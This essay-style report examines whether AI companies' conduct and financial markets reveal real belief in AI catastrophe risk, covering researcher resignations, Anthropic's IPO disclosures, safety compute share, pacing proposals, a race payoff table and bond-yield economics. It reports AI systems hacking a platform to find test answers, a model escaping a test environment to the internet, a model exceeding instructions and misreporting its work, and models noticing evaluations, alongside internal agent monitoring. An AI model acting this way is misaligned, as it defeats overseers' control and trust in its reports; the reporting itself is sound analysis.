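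American officials also say that caution has its own dangers. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, compares a slowdown to unilateral disarmament. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January memo in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Both men argue against slowing development, not against rehearsing for an accident, and a department needs rehearsals more if it accepts imperfect alignment.

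Triggers and rehearsals are the most common gaps in the table and among the easiest to fill. A government could take an ordinary exercise about a cyberattack on the water supply, replace the foreign hackers with an AI agent that nobody controls, and find out in a day who has the authority to disconnect the agent.

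## What AI companies say and what they do

The British government has not published a probability for an AI catastrophe, but some of the people who build the most capable AI systems have, and they are still building them. The companies' conduct helps explain why they continue.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his thread. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down in public. He thought that American companies might agree to slow down, but that preventing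 a global race could require a temporary ban on improving models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considers the risk from present models low, but worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon made the same distinction on CNN.

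Hubinger's estimate is more than three times the median that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction by 2100, and it covers a much shorter period. His view doesn't seem unusual inside the company. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees there tend to be more concerned, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

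Coxon's post soon had over 115 million views. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that the obvious difference this time was how many people saw it. Many of the new readers had never seen a specialist estimate the odds of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares the effect to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. People inside an AI company can use "10 percent" to mean that they are very uncertain about something new, but the public understood it as a safety warning.

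Some people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was a calculated attempt to scare people shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, was shocked and thought some of the messages could be "PR and marketing". Newport took the messages as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

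Coxon had little to gain financially from promoting Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. This is good evidence that he believes what he wrote. It is weaker evidence of what his colleagues believe, but Hubinger and Marks confirmed their own views while still working there. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he complained that a company under pressure to race eventually will.

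### What a risk factor is worth as evidence

In the prospectus it made public on October 26, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledges this concern within its organisation.

American securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks of buying them. Investors who lose money can sue if the company misled them or left out something important, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that proved unnecessary. Lawyers therefore include almost anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company doesn't have to say how likely each risk is, so the same warning about extinction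 could come from executives who think the chance is 25 percent or one in a million.

The State of AI draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that Anthropic used to risk little by talking about extinction, and even helped its brand by doing so, whereas a prospectus exposes the company to lawsuits. The warning would therefore be strong evidence of belief if the law punished exaggerating a risk as readily as omitting one. Suppose an investor is undecided about whether Anthropic's leaders take extinction seriously. If serious leaders would include the warning 95 percent of the time and cynical ones 60 percent, the warning should raise the investor's estimate that they are serious from 50 to 61 percent. But after Hubinger's post, even a cynical company would have found the warning hard to leave out. If cynical leaders would then include it 90 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only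 to 51 percent.

The length of the list is even less informative, because most of it isn't about existential risk. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, risk factors filled about 80 of 261 pages, compared with 38 of 277 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* wrongly treats all of those pages as being about existential risk. The list also covers hackers, the dispute with the Pentagon and the loss of big customers, two of which supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025.

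Specific admissions are better evidence than the sentence about humanity. Anthropic concedes that its models may notice when it is evaluating them, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. It also says that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. A company that only wanted to sound impressively dangerous would not need to disclose these present weaknesses in its product, though it might still do so for legal reasons.

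None of this put off enough investors to stop the sale. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic went public on November 19 in an offering of about $81 billion.

### What the 6 percent counts

The prospectus reviewed in September gave no figure for safety spending. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and staff. The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. In one sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety work.

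The 6 percent figure is safety's share of Anthropic's computing power, excluding the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of all computing must be smaller. It does not measure safety's share of budget or staff. On the other hand, Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The figure also covers a single week, which may not be typical.

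Nobody knows what share of its computing power a company should devote to safety research. If safety researchers lack ideas more than chips, doubling their computing power might achieve little.

The trend in the overall safety share will be more informative than its current level of 6 percent. The safety share was about 12 percent for research that AI carried out, and AI is doing more of the research. Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. If the safety shares of AI-run research and other research both stay the same, the overall share should rise as AI does more of the work. If the overall share stays at 6 percent during that shift, the safety share must have fallen in at least one of the two types of research.

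Anthropic also counts how often it stops its own AI agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring system screened every action before the agent carried it out. The system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. This monitoring suggests that Anthropic expects some trouble. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and Anthropic's admission about models that notice tests is a reason not to assume that the agents behave well.

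### An essay on slowing down, and two new models

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet.

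Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. These releases don't necessarily show hypocrisy, because Amodei had written that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and letting outsiders confirm this, rather than halting training or technical progress. A model released in late September was also probably close to finished in the middle of the month. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Coordination among companies in democracies, and then between governments, was to come later.

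The releases didn't break Anthropic's promise, but the promise required little. Someone who read only the headline would have expected more. In the prospectus, the company describes "continuous and overlapping" releases as part of staying at the frontier, and says new models increase usage and therefore revenue.

Anthropic has partly kept its promise about evaluators. In October, six people from METR began work inside the company, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the evaluators have less access than employees, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

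### OpenAI's pauses and the disaster exercises

OpenAI has paused some of its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Then a research model escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It abandoned training of the escaped model and held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly at staying within its instructions and reporting honestly on its work.

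An 11-day pause could use up nearly a fifth of a leading company's advantage, since the AI Futures Project estimated that the gap between the top American companies in 2025 was at most about two months. However, OpenAI released a different model on September 22, during the pause. Both pauses also followed specific failures, so they show that the company will act on an incident it can see, which is easier than acting on a 10 percent estimate of something that has never happened.

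The new rules may matter more because they last. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes training its frontier models without live internet access while its strongest models keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must prepare a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and the company reviews each model before employees use it and again before release. Outsiders could check most of this, but not whether an executive is sincerely worried.

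Anthropic, OpenAI and others have also privately acted out the aftermath of an AI system damaging banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies, according to an October Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. The exercises included how to educate Congress after a major incident, when lawmakers might try to slow or shut down AI development. OpenAI said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable and uses them to prepare for a variety of circumstances.

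An exercise of this kind costs little, like a fire drill, so even a company that put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would be wise to hold one. What the players practised matters more than whether the company held an exercise. Learning to disconnect a rogue model would protect the public, while learning to talk to Congress could help lawmakers respond sensibly or help the company avoid regulation.

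### Why two worried companies might both race

Coxon addressed why people would build something they think might kill them. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. He said that people at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first. When Anthropic discussed a slowdown in June, it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field, according to Quartz (2026).

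An invented example shows how this can happen even when nobody wants it. Two companies believe there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both race. If only one slows down, the risk falls to 9 percent, because the other keeps racing. If both slow down, it falls to 4 percent. Each company would earn $50 billion if both race and $45 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns $10 billion and its rival earns $80 billion. Each counts a catastrophe as a loss of $500 billion. The table gives earnings minus the expected loss, in billions of dollars.

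| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 35, B: −35 |
| A slows down | A: −35, B: 35 | A: 25, B: 25 |

If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −35 by slowing down. If B slows down, A gets 35 by racing and 25 by slowing down. So whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 0, though each would have got 25 if both had slowed down. An outsider who inferred from their racing that they thought the risk was small would be wrong.

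A promise to slow down wouldn't be enough, because each company would gain $10 billion by breaking it. They would need a law or contract with a penalty larger than that. But suppose each counted a catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 billion. Slowing down together would then be worth $5 billion to each, and racing while the other slowed down would be worth −$10 billion. Neither would want to cheat, so they would need only a way to check that the other had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could provide that check. Evaluators would help much less in the original example, where a company wants to race even if it is certain that its rival has slowed down.

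The race explanation also has a weakness in this example, because it assumes that both companies count the end of the world as a loss of only ten times a good year's earnings. If A instead counted the loss as $100 trillion, a 1-point reduction in risk would be worth $1 trillion, and A should slow down alone even though this would cost it $40 billion. To justify racing, A would have to believe that slowing down alone would cut the risk by less than 0.04 percentage points. That is possible in a field with many strong competitors. A company that says stopping alone changes little is making an estimate of this kind, and it should be willing to publish it.

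### Whether a careful leader lowers the risk

Amodei goes further and argues that Anthropic makes AI safer by being near the front of AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy Anthropic's safety methods, and competition for staff pushes them to do so. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, if Anthropic slowed down alone, the risk might rise from 10 to 11 percent because less careful companies would set the standard.

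There is some evidence that a leading AI company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt them too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). But Amodei accepts that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit isn't worth the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, since rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence its rivals this way to some extent without being in the lead, which weakens the case for leading.

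The theory is also convenient, since it recommends what an ambitious company would want to do anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts it would recognise this in time. Anthropic could address this doubt by naming in advance the test results that would make it stop, much as Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose triggers.

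### Money, publicity and disagreement inside the firm

Commercial interest explains why companies keep developing AI better than it explains why they warn about it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but it made an operating loss of $8 billion and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. It needs growth to pay for those plans. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the geneticists who restrained their own research in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves.

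AI companies may still profit from their warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", meaning that a company hypes its products by calling them dangerously good. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks calls for caution help the largest companies win over investors and shut out smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, objects that these companies are writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more official oversight.

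But publicity is a poor explanation for the belief itself. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that AI researchers have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, long before there was a product to sell. Coxon says that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press, and that colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". People who exaggerate for effect usually sound more frightened in public. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence is also hard to explain as publicity. Still, people with sincere fears may consider the business when they choose when and how to voice them.

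The warnings have also hurt share prices, at least briefly. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in market value on September 14 and 15, after Amodei's essay. The index recovered partly because he and Altman told investors that pacing wouldn't mean spending less. Altman put off OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026, calling even a 10 percent risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". That would be an expensive gesture if he had wanted to sell in 2026, but chip shares had fallen 29 percent over the summer, so he may also have had financial reasons to wait.

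People at the same company can hold different views. Coxon thought the danger justified leaving, while Hubinger shares his fear but stays because he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Someone could therefore find a gap between a company's words and conduct by comparing one employee's statements with a decision that others made. This is a common reason for such gaps in large organisations, but it explains less at Anthropic if Marks is right that senior staff worry most, because the people who make the decisions are then also the ones who fear the outcome. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

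### Conduct that would separate the explanations

It would be more useful to see what a company does when the usual excuse no longer applies than to hear more warnings, which every explanation allows for. A company that races only because its rivals do should support a law that binds all of them and slow down once it can confirm that the others have, while one that races for money will find fault with each agreement it is offered. Amodei now calls for legislation with audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, which fits the race explanation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, think companies can pace themselves. Elon Musk doubts that research will slow at all, but says companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

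Someone who believes AI should be built by careful developers should be willing to give up some of a lead for safety. A company would show this willingness if it were clearly ahead, found a warning sign that nobody outside knew about, and delayed a model that customers wanted while explaining why. Commercial interest couldn't easily account for that decision. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, but a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so there was a commercial reason to delay it too.

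Computing power is one way to measure a slowdown. Anthropic considers it among the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. A company could therefore slow down while still buying chips and selling its existing models, so Anthropic's $518 billion plan doesn't by itself contradict Amodei's essay.

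Companies would have reasons to cheat by labelling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand this, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. An auditor could then detect a fall from 66 to 20 percent, but not a token cut of a few points.

Anthropic expects its own measurements to change if companies coordinate to slow down. If they reach a binding agreement and the share going to safety is still about 6 percent a year later, Anthropic will no longer be able to attribute that share to competition.

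## What savings, bond yields and insurance reveal

Some economists use interest rates to infer what people collectively believe about AI. Lending the US government $1,000 for 30 years makes sense only if the lender expects to be alive when the money is repaid and to have some use for it then. Many people and institutions decide whether to make such loans, and they can do so without the competitive pressure on an AI company, which may race because its rivals do, whatever its managers think of the danger.

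### How a belief about AI changes the interest rate

The rate that matters is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose a saver gives up $1 today and gets back e^*r* dollars of the same buying power in a year. Impatience reduces the value of that repayment by a factor of e^(−ρ). If the yearly risk of extinction is δ, the saver has only an e^(−δ) chance of being there to collect. An extra dollar also means less to someone who has become richer, so if consumption grows by *G* over the year, the dollar is worth e^(−γ*G*) as much. As in the models of Weitzman and Jones, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The saver has no reason to lend either more or less when

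1 = e^(*r* − ρ − δ) × the average of e^(−γ*G*).

If *G* follows a normal distribution with mean *g* and variance σ², the average is e^(−γ*g* + γ²σ²/2), just as in Weitzman's calculation. Taking logarithms gives

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²σ².

Impatience, a risk of extinction and expected growth all make people less willing to save, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more in case things go badly.

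*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this standard theory to AI. It defines transformative AI going well as growth above 30 percent a year, and going badly as extinction. With impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1, ordinary growth of 1 percent per person gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The prospect of extinction also raises the rate, because it gives people even less reason to save than the prospect of being rich does.

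A 10 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1.05 percent a year, so it adds about one percentage point to a ten-year interest rate. The table compares this effect with those of other beliefs, assuming a γ of 1 and normal growth of 2 percent.

| Belief | Points added to the 10-year real rate | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is certain to be 1 point faster | 1.0 | 1.0 |
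| 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and no risk after that | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 10% chance of 30% growth for ten years, then normal growth | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The effect in the third row is small, even though a 10 percent chance of such growth raises average growth by nearly 3 points, because the interest rate depends on the average value of an extra dollar. After ten years of 30 percent growth, people would be nearly 14 times as rich, and a dollar from an old bond would hardly matter to them. For a bondholder, a small chance of enormous wealth therefore has almost the same effect as an equal chance of extinction, so the bond's price can't show whether investors are allowing for wealth or extinction.

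The last row uses the median forecast of AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Bond yields often move by 0.04 points in a day for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody could detect from yields whether investors shared that forecast, let alone the superforecasters' lower one of 0.38 percent. If investors shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, yields would be about a percentage point higher.

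### The argument from low rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information.) They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

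The argument holds only if real interest rates rise with expected growth in practice as well as in theory, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues thought those studies had measured real rates badly by estimating future inflation from past inflation. Their own study used bonds whose payments rise with prices, which show the real rate directly, and supplemented them with professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of government default risk from the rates.

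In these data, real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth over the next ten years, and rose when those forecasts rose. Higher ten-year real rates were also followed by faster growth over the next decade. To get better evidence of whether growth expectations raise real rates, the economists looked at valuable new patents, which raise growth expectations for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. They again found that real rates went up.

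*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; updated July 2026) reports that a revised paper from June 2026 still finds this relationship for medium-term rates across countries. The revised paper also explains that rates could fall if AI makes people less certain about their future consumption.

This is good evidence about ordinary growth, but no country in the data expected 30 percent growth or human extinction. The original paper also describes cases in which rapid growth wouldn't raise rates. If people care only about keeping up with their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI leads to new products such as a treatment that adds 20 years of life, an extra dollar may remain valuable however rich people become, so they would still have a reason to save. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which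 raises rates in every model in the paper.

Real rates are no longer low. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds, known as TIPS, rose from −0.6 percent at the end of 2021 to 2.91 percent in July 2026, according to Richter (2026) in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903 percent, the highest at an auction of that maturity since 2002.

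The rise in yields has explanations other than investors beginning to expect transformative AI. The Federal Reserve had pushed yields down by buying bonds during the pandemic, then stopped buying them. Richter also points to fears about inflation and government debt.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Using four daily estimates, they added up the movements in the three days around each major AI release. If AI news were behind the rise, the totals should be positive, but they were between −0.23 and −0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve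 meetings explained none, so most of it remains unexplained.

The level of rates is still useful for ruling out extreme beliefs. If investors as a group saw a 50 percent chance that within ten years they would be either dead or too rich to care about money, the ten-year real rate would be about seven percentage points higher than without that belief. The actual rate is 2.9 percent, which impatience of 1 percent and ordinary growth of 1.9 percent would explain without AI. Anyone who expects AI to upend the whole economy in the next few years has to think the bond market is wrong. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not yet shown up in interest rates.

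A 10 percent chance of transformative AI would add about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. That would be hard to detect, because long-term real yields have moved by more than three points in five years for reasons economists can't fully explain. The argument from low rates was therefore always much stronger against people confident that transformative AI is near than against those who think it unlikely but worth planning for.

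It is also unclear who would correct the market if it were wrong. An investor who expects extinction could borrow for 30 years at a fixed rate and spend the money, but few banks would lend much for that purpose. Betting that bond prices will fall pays off only if other investors come to share the fear early enough for the investor to spend the profit.

### What happened to yields when new models came out

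Andrews and Farboodi study changes in US government bond yields around major AI model releases, so they don't have to explain the level of rates. They used 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, starting with ChatGPT's, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and measured yields for six weeks before and after each. If investors learned something about the distant future from a new model, long-term yields should have moved.

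US Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, which is large for that market, and yields were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts often had early access to the models, so some of the news may have leaked.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated encouraging releases from disappointing ones. They used Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and checked whether its median date for general AI moved closer or further away around each release. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 encouraging releases, but the changes around the other 13 were small and might have been chance.

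The researchers repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce such results. For all 30 releases, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time in the three weeks on either side of a release, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over six weeks on either side, it would occur 13 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. For the encouraging releases, the figures were 0.7 and 4 percent. A second test with different assumptions about the data gave weaker results.

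This finding is uncertain, partly because more than half of the release dates were in 2025. Most days that year fell within six weeks of several releases, so separating their effects requires a statistical model. Dropping any one date makes little difference, but dropping certain pairs or trios makes the result for encouraging releases statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price also mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates, although several of the leading laboratories use its chips. If bond traders learned a lot about the economy of the 2040s from a new model, traders in the best-known AI stock would probably have learned something too.

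Even so, Christensen and Rudebusch found that yields fell around AI releases, using a shorter window and estimates that remove the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO, a large bond investor, also finds in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* that yields have tended to fall around major AI news. These results make a simple statistical mistake less likely, though they are not independent confirmations, because all three studies look at many of the same releases.

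### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the formula, faster growth raises the real rate, so good news about AI should have pushed yields up. Andrews and Farboodi calculate what investors would have to believe for the simple model to fit the fall in yields. With a γ of 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money loses its value) by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total.

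Neither reading is believable on its own. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.9 points, it must have started at 2.9 percent or more, or at least about one in four over a decade. Few bond investors can have been that worried or that hopeful in 2022, and 30 increasingly capable models would be a strange reason for them to lower their estimates.

Andrews and Farboodi also test whether changes in the perceived chance of an extreme outcome could alone explain the movements in bond prices. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction. A lower risk of extinction should therefore raise both prices by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. But the ratio changed at longer maturities, so investors must have revised some other belief as well, perhaps about inflation.

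The simple model probably goes wrong by treating everyone as a single person who receives the whole economy's income. The people who buy safe bonds may not be the ones who gain from AI. Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI can do most human work and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. It falls because workers who depend on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save heavily for a future in which their labour is worth less. In the formula, *g* should be the growth that bond buyers expect for themselves. If that falls from 2 percent to 1 and γ is 2, the rate drops by two percentage points however fast the economy grows.

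Andrews and Farboodi describe a finding by Daniel Björkegren that fits this explanation. Yields fell around the release of closed models, whose weights companies keep private, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. Investors may think that open models will spread the gains more widely. But there have been fewer important open models, so investors may just have been reacting to other news.

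Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, suggests a more optimistic mechanism, in which AI makes wealthy people wealthier. They save a larger share of their income than other people, and some of those savings go into safe bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. On this account, yields would fall even if everyone expected to consume more in future.

A third explanation is that investors may accept a lower yield on US government debt because they see less risk in it. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have argued that if AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue will rise and the government will find it easier to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi are doubtful, because the price of insurance against an American default did not show the same pattern. Their objection is fair, but the insurance they examined covered only five years, and worries about American debt mostly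 concern later decades.

Fear of a disaster that people survive would also lower yields. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that AI causes a collapse in which consumption halves. With a γ of 2, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to the survivors, so the average value of a dollar next year rises by 3 percent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03) and the real rate falls by about three points. A 1 percent yearly chance of *extinction* would raise the rate by one point. Investors who gave each outcome a 1 percent chance would therefore push rates down, and an observer who knew only the extinction theory would conclude that they weren't worried. Andrews and Farboodi mention this kind of explanation, citing Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). The explanation depends on bonds still paying out after the disaster.

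Some economists still expect AI to raise rates. The Institute of International Finance and Barclays, both quoted in a Reuters column, argue that productive new technology and heavy investment increase the demand for borrowing. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives a projection that the five biggest builders of AI data centres will have nearly $1 trillion in yearly capital spending by 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. But total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the American economy since 2018, partly because people are building fewer houses.

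Bond investors seem to expect AI to affect the whole economy, since there would otherwise be no reason for chatbot releases to move the yield on a 20-year government bond. We can't tell from these data whether the investors are hopeful, frightened or merely richer.

### Whether households are saving for a different future

Bond yields reflect the views of large investors more than those of ordinary families, so household saving is worth examining separately. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) draws on surveys of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. In the second survey, about 10 percent feared losing their own job because of AI.

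Those workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year, after the researchers adjusted for income, age and other differences. Economists would normally expect them to save more while they still had wages. Among all workers, the share who expected to save less rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2025.

Many of these people may have had no money left to save. Among workers who could afford less in 2025 than the year before, 35 percent expected to save a smaller share of their income, compared with 11 percent of those whose buying power had not fallen. Chapleau and colleagues found that money troubles and fear of AI reinforced each other. Someone who expects to be laid off next month may also expect to save less because their wages will stop.

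The wording also matters, because the researchers describe the saving rate as the share of income that people planned to save rather than spend or invest. A worker who responded to the threat of AI by moving money from a savings account into technology shares might therefore say they expected to save less, though an economist would say they were saving just as much. The survey also records only plans, and nobody checked what people did afterwards.

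The evidence still differs sharply from theory. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human work, and the wages people used to earn go to the owners of AI in proportion to their wealth when it arrived. Each household therefore saves to get richer than the others before then, and the saving rate starts at around 80 percent. Since every household does the same, none gets ahead, and they all give up consumption for nothing.

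Interest rates rise sharply in this model even though households save heavily. Only owning capital gives a household a claim on AI's future earnings, so bond sellers must offer a very high return to compete. One-year rates reach about 10 or 16 percent, depending on whose forecast of AI's arrival households believe, compared with 3 percent if wealth brings no such advantage.

Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme. The model assumes that every household knows and believes AI specialists' forecasts, but only one worker in ten in the survey feared for their own job. Maresca's two papers also start from much the same expectation about AI but arrive at interest rates of 16 percent and nearly zero, which is a larger problem for anyone trying to infer beliefs from prices. Quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca says that the two papers bracket the range of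 theoretical possibilities.

According to Horwich, the US personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI came to public attention and is near historic lows. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves.

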